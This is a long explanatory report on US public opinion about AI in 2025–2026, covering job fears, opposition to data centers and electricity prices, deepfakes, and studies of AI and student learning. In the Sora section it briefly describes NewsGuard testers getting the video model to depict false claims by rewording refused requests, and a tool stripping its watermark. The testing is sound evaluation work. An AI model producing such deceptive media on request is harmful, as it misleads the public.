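A gap this large can have almost no effect on national statistics. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and that the unemployed did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* acknowledges that the method might miss small disruptions, though it would detect a major one.

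The job losses in the "Canaries" figures are small. The most exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11% fall there eliminated about 6% of the age group's jobs, before growth elsewhere made up most of the loss. Since the age group is less than a tenth of the payroll sample, the initial loss was under 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an even smaller disruption on an online marketplace for freelancers, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

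The class of 2026 was a better test because AI was much more common in offices by then. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates was 7.3%, according to reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying *The Washington Post*. Summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Recent graduates' unemployment also had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

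Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job whether or not they were looking for one, because the usual unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly in 2026.

This result and the "Canaries" result could both be correct. If a computer science graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant, she is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but the household survey records her as employed. Her parents may still feel that something has gone wrong. The household survey also includes far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a moderate effect.

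Graduates may also be too narrow a group to look at. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Yet *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the decline in exposed occupations fell on young workers without a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Young call-centre workers may have more to fear from chatbots than newly qualified engineers do, though they appear less often in news stories about AI.

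Unemployment among all workers was 4.1% in June 2026, far below Amodei's 10–20%. His five-year window runs until 2030, so he could still be right. In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his account of what AI would do to jobs. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026).

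### The country's jobs and one's own

American workers were not especially worried about their own jobs when the warnings began. A month after Amodei's forecast, 35% told YouGov they feared for their job or hours, the same share as in 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. Only employed people answered, so the margin of error is wider than for the full poll, but a 17-point drop is too large to be chance.

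One guess is that many of them had spent two years hearing about AI, and perhaps using it, while their own workplace stayed much the same. But the same poll found Americans more negative about AI's effects on society than in the spring, so fear for one's own job is a poor explanation for that part of the rise in concern.

Questions about the country's jobs give a different picture, and expectations have worsened since.

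| Pollster | What people expect AI to do | All adults | Young adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) | 62%, then 75% (ages 18–29) |
| Pew Research Center | Lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) | 61%, then 73% (under 30) |
| Quinnipiac University | Reduce job opportunities | 56% (2025), 70% (2026) | 81% in 2026 (Generation Z) |

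*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum) reports Quinnipiac's overall figures, and Fortune (2026) reports the Generation Z figure. The increases at Gallup and Pew Research Center are smaller than Quinnipiac's but also clearly larger than sampling error. Gallup's figure was 75% before it dipped to 73%, so it is now only four points above its earlier level. Most Americans expected job losses well before Amodei's interview.

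These fears are consistent with the studies that find little damage so far. Pew asks about the next twenty years, and a person can believe that almost nobody had lost a job to AI by 2026 and still expect millions to lose theirs by 2046. The polls can't show whether such expectations are right, but they suggest that people formed them mostly from what they heard and from what they saw AI do, since few could have lost a job to it.

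People can also expect job losses nationally without doing anything about it, whereas someone who fears for her own job might save more, retrain or vote differently. According to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI*, more than 70% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". That is twice the share of workers who told YouGov they were worried about their own job or hours.

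### Why adults under 30 turned against AI

Pew's surveys show a long plateau in general concern about AI, but the trend differs by age. Among people aged 30 and over, nearly all of the rise came in the first two years after 2021. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, and in June 2026 a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

Gallup found an even sharper change. In 2023, 30% of adults aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. The share fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, eight points above the figure for all adults. Estimates for one age group are less precise than those for the whole country, but Gallup and Pew asked different questions and found opinion moving in the same direction.

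Fear of job losses is an obvious explanation for young graduates' concern about AI, since they are applying for entry-level work. Gallup found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026, while the share who see more harm than good in AI rose by 11. Only 5% now expect it to increase the number of jobs, down from 14%.

But young adults began to turn against AI too early for the warnings of 2025 to have started it. The share who said AI does more harm than good had already risen by nine points when Gallup finished its interviews on 12 May that year, more than two weeks before Amodei's interview. Young adults were also less pessimistic about jobs at the time, with 62% expecting AI to reduce them, compared with 73% of all adults. Yet they were already more likely than average to say that AI does more harm than good, so something besides their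 view of the job market must have contributed.

The same mismatch appears in other polls. Pew found that adults aged 65 and over are about as concerned about AI as those under 30, though they are a bit less likely to expect job losses and few will be looking for work. A CBS News/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. Quinnipiac's poll is the exception, as it found Generation Z to be the most pessimistic generation.

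However, people who expect the same job losses may not worry about them equally. A 24-year-old and a 62-year-old may both tell Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, but the older one can plan to retire before that happens, while the younger one hoped to start a career in those years. Fear of job losses is therefore a plausible reason for much of the increase after May 2025, when young adults' expectations worsened most, but a weaker explanation for why they had begun to view AI less favorably the year before.

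## Local opposition to data centers

In March 2025, 65% of American voters supported building data centers around the country and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, support had fallen to about 36% and opposition had risen to 53%, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). No long-running survey on AI in general recorded nearly as large a swing. Opposition also rose by more than 30 points on each of the firm's questions about data centers in voters' own area and on land near their homes.

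| Where the data center would go | Opposed, March 2025 | Opposed, December 2025 | Opposed, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| The voter's local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| Near the voter's home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

Early in 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their community, so much of the early support was probably shallow. But nationally, opposition grew by 39 points while support fell by 29, so voters without an opinion account for only about a quarter of that growth.

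### How a data center can raise a household's bill

Opponents often complain about electricity prices. The best-documented example comes from the region of PJM Interconnection, the largest U.S. grid operator, which serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a reserve and asks plant owners what they would charge to be ready. It then accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every winner the price of the most expensive offer it accepted, which is called the capacity price. Customers pay for this through their bills.

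Suppose ten plants of equal size make offers, nine of them at $30 or less and the tenth at $270. If the region needs nine plants, each gets $30. If a new data center means the region needs the tenth, all ten get $270, so everyone pays more for capacity, including existing homes for the capacity they were already using.

Something similar happened in July 2024, when PJM bought capacity for the year starting in June 2025. The price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, as PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) shows. A home that draws 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 megawatts) at the peak accounted for about $26 a year at the old price and $246 at the new one:

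0.0025 × $28.92 × 365 ≈ $26

0.0025 × $269.92 × 365 ≈ $246

The difference is $220 a year, or about $18 a month. Real bills vary, because some utilities own power plants or have long contracts, and the calculation ignores the reserve. Around Baltimore, where power lines can bring in only a limited amount of cheap capacity, the price was $466.35 and the same home accounted for about $426 a year.

The old price was the lowest in at least ten years, which makes the increase look more dramatic. The new price was 64% higher than the $164.77 that PJM paid for 2018/19. The increase also had causes other than data centers. Power plants had retired, PJM had raised its reserve target from 14.7% to 17.8%, and new rules gave many plants less credit for being available in an emergency. These changes left so little spare supply that PJM turned down only 20.7 megawatts of year-round capacity, out of more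 than 135,000 megawatts on offer.

In the July 2024 auction, new power plants supplied only 110 megawatts, while PJM's forecast of peak demand had grown by 3,243 megawatts. The next auction, a year later, reached the maximum price that federal regulators allowed, $329.17, according to PJM (2025). High prices should attract new plants, which would eventually bring prices down, but construction has been slow. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame obstacles outside the market in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM expects peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because of data centers.

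Data centers also need power lines and substations. In October 2025, the grid operator PJM was considering several ways to connect large data centers. All of them would have made every customer pay part of the cost of the new transmission lines, according to Monitoring Analytics (2025), the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. State regulators then decide how a utility divides its costs among homes, shops and factories. They can protect households by making a data center pay for its own connection, or by requiring it to sign a long contract so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment it stops using.

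### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centers. The 2025/26 figure below is the difference between two of its estimates, both reported by the trade publication Utility Dive.

| Year of supply | Total cost of the auction | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
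| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

If the household in the example paid in the same proportion, roughly $155 of its $246 would be due to data centers. That estimate is probably too high, because data centers also buy capacity and pay some of the extra cost themselves. The price cap may explain part of the falling share, since more demand can't raise the price once it reaches the cap. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data centers put less strain on the system. In the latest auction, PJM paid the maximum price and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed, BTW Media reported.

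About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so customers pay for the demand it forecasts, whether or not the data centers open. A town that blocks a project might therefore save money for people several states away, but only if PJM removes the project from its forecast before the auction.

Capacity is also just one part of the price of electricity. From January to July 2026, the capacity costs that the monitor attributes to data centers made up 9% of PJM's wholesale price, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). That is about $105 a year for a home that uses 10 megawatt-hours annually. The wholesale price had risen by almost $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so even if the whole $10.48 had been new, it would explain only 28% of the rise. But the monitor's figure leaves out data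 centers' effect on energy and transmission prices, so their full share must be larger than 9%.

### When new customers make electricity cheaper

A data center can also lower other people's bills. Much of what a utility spends, such as on poles, wires and existing plants, stays the same however much electricity it sells. For example, if a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, it has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, that charge drops to $83. If the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year to serve the data center, the charge rises to $108. It stays at $100 if the extra spending is $200 million a year.

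Some evidence supports the cheaper outcome. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. Those years mostly came before the largest AI data centers, and many utilities still had spare capacity. The result is weak evidence about PJM in 2026, where almost any large new customer requires new supply.

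On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because all customers buy capacity at the same auction. He wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy capacity separately under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay for data centers that might never open.

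### Water, land, noise and air

Data centers use water mainly for cooling. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites the case of Tucson, Arizona, a desert city where residents opposed a proposed data center because of the water it would consume. The city council voted in August 2025 not to annex the site.

Figures for AI's water use vary widely. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.000085 gallons, or a third of a millilitre. A year earlier, *The Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 takes 519 millilitres, about 1,600 times as much. They included water that evaporates at the power plants supplying the electricity, and they assumed a longer answer from an older model. Altman didn't explain how he calculated his figure.

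A town needs to know how much water one building will take from the local supply on the hottest days, and neither estimate is much use for that. Cooling systems that recirculate their water use less of it but often need more electricity, so a developer can reduce complaints about water but worsen those about electricity. In November 2026, voters in one Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). That amount, about what 330 American households use, would be a heavy demand on a village well but hardly noticeable in a large city.

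The biggest dispute over land is in Prince William County, Virginia, where two developers planned a $24.7 billion complex close to historic sites. Activists filed at least three lawsuits, and the project was still on hold in March 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025). In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar worried about a $1.5 billion data center's noise, appearance and effect on house prices. The town removed data centers from its zoning code in October 2024, which ended the project.

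Air pollution became the main issue in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines there to power its data center before it had air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes how local Black-led groups challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight. The article traces the national movement largely to Memphis, but Data Center Watch records an earlier case in Cascade Locks, Oregon, where voters recalled two officials over a data center in June 2023, a year before xAI announced its Memphis site.

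The Memphis dispute also shows a problem with asking data centers to bring their own power plants. Doing so would protect customers across the region from higher bills, but if the plants burn gas on site, the neighbors breathe the exhaust. Data Center Watch found that projects with their own power supply are likely to attract more opposition.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Most news reports on canceled data centers rely on Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, according to Fortune (2026). It sells detailed versions of its reports, so it benefits if developers see local opposition as a serious risk.

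Its first report found that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects over about two years and delayed another $46 billion. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse permission or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. A delayed project has fallen behind its original schedule, but the developer is still seeking approval.

Two projects, the complex in Prince William County and a $14 billion development in Arizona, account for 60% of the $64 billion total. The company Tract withdrew the Arizona project in May 2024. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support, but the original $14 billion still counts as blocked. Some of the "delayed" projects had already won county or city approval when the report came out. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming the delays on opposition alone would be too simple.

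Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) put the value of data center projects blocked or delayed from April to June 2025 at $98 billion, more than in the previous two years together. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) reported a total of about $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

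Polls found more opposition that summer than in the spring, so the drop doesn't mean that opponents were giving up. It may have happened because developers avoided hostile towns or because there were fewer decisions to make. The number of projects is a better guide than their value, because one huge proposal can distort a quarter's total.

Local opposition is one of several causes of construction delays. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centers due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as reasons. People in the industry still take local opposition seriously. Andy Cvengros, who helps run the data center practice at the property company JLL, told Fortune that in seven or eight of his recent deals, opponents had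 gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs.

### From the 2025 elections to moratoriums

Electricity bills were an issue in three states' elections on 4 November 2025. After a series of rate increases in Georgia, two Democrats each won more than 60% of the vote for seats on the commission that regulates the state's main electric utility. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, after promising to make them pay their fair share. In New Jersey, where PJM's capacity price had helped push up bills by 17% to 20% that June, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship after promising to freeze utility rates.

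Data centers may explain only part of these results. Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, and electricity bills can rise for other reasons. In Georgia, customers were also paying for a nuclear plant that had cost billions more than planned. The effect of data centers is clearer in a smaller race, for a Republican-held seat in Virginia's legislature. John McAuliff, a Democrat, won it with a campaign focused on data centers, in an area where developers were building many of them. Support for data centers among Virginia's voters had meanwhile fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

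Many opponents then began to demand moratoriums, which temporarily stop all new projects. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide versions in early 2026. Maine's lawmakers passed a bill to pause data centers above 20 megawatts until October 2027, but the state fell one House vote short of imposing the ban, according to Data Center Watch. Tulsa, Oklahoma, adopted a moratorium for the rest of the year. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had encouraged the industry to come to the state, paused all new data center connections to the grid during an energy audit. New York paused permits for large data centers. National politicians of both parties also took up the cause.

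On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the successful measures were narrower than the bans and halts to construction that Mother Jones described. Several apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days.

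About 77% of the votes went to the restrictions. Slade and colleagues, who write for an outlet that campaigns against the industry, counted around 266,000 votes, or only about 6,500 per measure. The votes also took place only where someone had cared enough to put the question on the ballot, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The results are strong evidence of how communities respond when a proposal reaches them, but they don't show how the country as a whole would vote.

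### AI or any large neighbor?

People might oppose a data center because they dislike AI or because they would dislike any huge building next door. To look into this, Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 about four kinds of projects in their area. He scored the answers from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). Data centers scored 0.51, well above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and online retailers' warehouses (0.61).

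People who expected a data center to raise electricity prices were much less likely to support one. But they often also expected pollution and a worse quality of life, and when Ansolabehere accounted for those expectations, the apparent effect of electricity prices fell by about half. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else he measured. But the term is vague and can cover noise, traffic and pollution, and someone who opposes a project for another reason may well say that it would make life worse.

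Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that in March 2026, 71% of adults opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community.

As in general polls on AI, the level of opposition depends on the answers a poll offers. Gallup recorded almost everyone as for or against. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), whose survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, found only 49% opposed in February and March.

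The reasons people give also depend on the answers they are offered. Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). When Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words, half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Around a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Objections to AI itself came mostly from the remaining opponents.

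Mentioning AI doesn't seem to make many more people oppose data centers. In April 2026, Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. In the first group, 55% opposed building them nationally, compared with 51% in the second. If the groups were the same size, that gap is within the margin of error for the difference, and there was almost no gap for local projects. But many voters probably think of AI when they hear "data center", so the second group may have had it in mind too.

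The Annenberg researchers have better evidence because they asked about both data centers and AI in the spring of 2026 and again that summer. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. If a growing dislike of AI had caused the increase in opposition, that share should have risen too.

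Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet opposition to a nearby data center was similar in the two groups, at 64% of non-users and 60% of the heaviest users.

AI's environmental impact is a partial exception, since it connects the local complaints to the technology. In a 2025 poll by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about this impact. Gallup found that 78% of people who worry about the environment opposed a local data center, against 52% of those who don't. The gap was much smaller between people who do and don't worry about the availability and cost of energy (73% against 65%).

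Some opponents might change their minds if they were paid enough. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked those who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, which would cover the $220 yearly increase in PJM's capacity charge for 45 years, and about 22% wanted more than $1 million. People may name a high price when no real money is on offer, but the answers suggest that most of them would want more than a developer's promise to protect their electricity bills.

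## Fake media, schoolwork and the fear of losing human skills

In June 2025, 62% of Americans told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week. This everyday contact isn't tied to a specific event, so it is hard to tell when it affected opinion. The best evidence from early 2025 comes from YouGov, which asked the same questions in March and June.

| What Americans said | March 2025 | June 2025 |
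|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) | 58% | 63% |
| Very concerned about people depending more on technology | 45% | 50% |
| Very concerned about a loss of human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% |
| Don't trust AI much or at all to give accurate information | 43% | 50% |

Each of the four worries rose by five points, slightly less than the margin of error for a change between two of these polls, so no single increase is certain. The rise in all four is slightly stronger evidence of a real change, though a sample that happened to include more pessimistic people would also raise every figure.

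The seven-point rise in distrust is larger than the margin of error. Distrust is also the survey item that people can most easily judge for themselves. Nearly half of Americans had used AI to look up an answer, and some of them must have noticed a wrong one.

### Fake videos and slop

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound from a written description, along with an app for sharing them. Users could record themselves once and then appear in any scene they liked, as OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains. People downloaded the app a million times in five days, although it was available only in the United States and Canada. A month later it was still near the top of the download charts and had attracted a long list of complaints, according to Combs (2025), in *Innovation or digital deception?*

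In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested the video model for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They requested videos of 20 false claims that were then spreading online. Sora produced 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt and the other five after the testers reworded their requests. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl, though it wasn't a sponsor. The testers left out claims about named public officials, whom OpenAI had tried to stop people from depicting, so the 80% success rate doesn't apply to every kind of false claim.

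The test also doesn't show whether anybody would believe the videos. The best evidence on that is three Sora clips that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. They drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to think they were real even though each one carried a "Sora" watermark. (A free online tool removed the watermark from another video in about four minutes.)

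Politicians used fake videos too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in October Trump posted one of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wearing a sombrero and a mustache, and Governor Newsom's account posted fakes of Vice President Vance. Few people probably thought the Jeffries video was real.

Fakes can do harm by leading people to believe a false video or stop believing a true one. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

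Much AI content is merely bad. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) was "slop", which the dictionary defines as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. Its examples include absurd videos, junky books and reports that waste colleagues' time, known as "workslop". When OpenAI launched Sora, it promised to address worries about "RL-sloptimized feeds", meaning feeds of slop run by an algorithm that has learned to keep people watching.

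According to *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'* (Furman, 2025), the dictionary's editors choose a word partly because more people are looking it up, so the choice is good evidence of attention. Greg Barlow, the company's president, called slop "almost a defiant word", used by people who want things that are real. He may be right, but people can also look up a word simply because they don't know it.

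Sora 2 appeared three months after YouGov's June poll, so it can't have caused the spring increase in worry about deepfakes. Earlier AI videos might have, since they had become more common on TikTok and YouTube over the previous year. Sora was no longer available by 26 April 2026.

### Homework and the MIT essay study

An essay written at home used to be reasonable evidence that a student could write one. Now a chatbot can write it in seconds. Reliable figures on this kind of cheating are hard to get because surveys depend on students' honesty and successful cheating leaves little trace. Cheating is unfair to classmates, but many people also worry about its effect on the student who cheats. A teacher in her forties told Pew that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving "with our own human brains".

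Research on this question became news in June 2025, when *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) described an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 54 adults, mostly students, from five universities around Boston. Participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, an American college entrance test, such as whether people should always think before they speak. They were randomly divided into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google with its AI answers switched off, and the third used no tools.

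Each participant wrote three essays, in sessions spread over four months, while wearing a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers then estimated connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different electrodes were linked. Connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. By the third session they were mostly copying and pasting, which probably helps explain why they couldn't remember the words.

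The more alarming claim comes from a fourth session, in which 18 of the participants switched conditions and returned to a topic they had already written about. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its third essay. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as "cognitive debt", meaning that effort saved now leads to weaker thinking later. But those who switched from no tools to ChatGPT showed more connectivity than before. That could mean that AI does less harm to students who first do the work themselves, or only that rewriting an old essay differs from starting a new one.

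The percentages make this session look more solid than it was, because each group had only nine people. Kosmyna and colleagues report in their discussion that 78% of the former ChatGPT users (seven people) couldn't quote anything from their essay, compared with 11% of the other group (one person). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues' *Comment on* the study (2026) points out that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately. They calculate that an experiment with this design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

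Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used Google could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing, so relying on an outside tool did not by itself impair memory. Weaker connectivity may also reflect attention or motivation. Stronger connectivity is not always better, and Kosmyna herself told Scientific American in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that it can be a sign of deep engagement, inefficient thinking or an overwhelmed mind.

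The researchers studied one chatbot and one kind of task. They did not test whether ChatGPT users had become worse at thinking in general, or whether their brains had changed in any lasting way. The study had still not passed peer review when WBUR (2025) covered it in September.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain rot". The request was fair, but *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contributed to the alarm. Its abstract refers to a "likely decrease in learning skills", which is a strong conclusion to draw from 54 people. Kosmyna and Hauptmann also complained that many people had used chatbots to summarise the paper, which tells language models to read only one table.

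The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) complained of "low quality coverage" on 21 June, six days before YouGov began its interviews, so the headlines could have contributed to YouGov's June figures. They can hardly explain Pew's figures, because Pew began interviewing the day before the paper came out and finished within a week.

### Evidence from larger groups of students

Stronger evidence about learning comes from a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with adaptive tutoring software over ten years. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper proposing a tool to help people notice how much thinking they leave to AI, students spent far less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT was released. They later did worse on supervised questions meant to test what they remembered. These results are closer to what parents and teachers care about than an EEG reading. But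 students weren't randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

*PAUSE* also cites a survey in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge. This is weaker evidence, because students who already struggled to remember their lessons had more reason to use a chatbot.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, raises the concern that relying on AI could become a vicious circle, but doesn't demonstrate that this happens. A student who leaves the difficult thinking to AI would get less practice, find the next assignment harder and so need AI more. More advanced students, and those with more experience of AI, were not automatically more careful about how they used it.

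People can lose some skills without much harm. Few adults do long division by hand, but they can rely on calculators, which are almost never wrong. Half of Americans, however, don't trust AI to give accurate information. Someone who can't write an argument will also struggle to notice when a chatbot has written a bad one.

How students use AI probably matters more than whether they use it. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that chatbots work best as tutors when they guide students to ask reflective questions instead of simply providing answers. The ChatGPT users at MIT had 20 minutes to finish an essay, so they had little reason to use it that way.

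### The abilities people expect to lose

Americans expect AI to damage some abilities more than others. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked them how increased use of AI would affect four abilities.

| People's ability to | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Form meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Make difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
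| Solve problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Answers are most lopsided on relationships, where pessimists outnumber optimists ten to one. AI companions are one reason for concern, but AI can also reduce trust between people who never talk to a chatbot for company. *PAUSE* describes a 2023 experiment in which AI drafted people's email replies. The replies became more polished and more positive, but recipients who suspected that AI was involved trusted the sender less. When any warm message might come from a chatbot, people who write their own may also be distrusted.

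Pew asked about people in general, and respondents may have been thinking of others rather than themselves. In the same poll, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with their own daily activities. These answers are compatible, since someone can accept help with a shopping list and still worry that children will never learn to write.

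### Do people who use AI worry less?

Regular users are much more hopeful about AI, as YouGov's June poll showed, with 51% of weekly users expecting positive effects on society and 27% negative ones. They were 32% of the sample, and 26% of all respondents expected positive effects, so only about 14% of everyone else can have done so:

(26 − 0.32 × 51) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 14%

About 63% of the people who expected positive effects from AI used it weekly, compared with 18% of those who expected negative ones. People may lose their fear of AI once they find it useful, or hopeful people may be more willing to try it. Age, education and type of work could also affect both use and opinion. A single poll can't separate these explanations, and all of them may be partly true.

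Familiarity with AI does not necessarily reassure people. About 74% of Americans under 30 told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. But 61% of the younger group expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of the older group, who were also more likely to say they weren't sure. Using AI might make people both more hopeful about its benefits and more worried about depending on it. For example, a student who has ChatGPT write every essay is well placed to notice which skills she has stopped practising.

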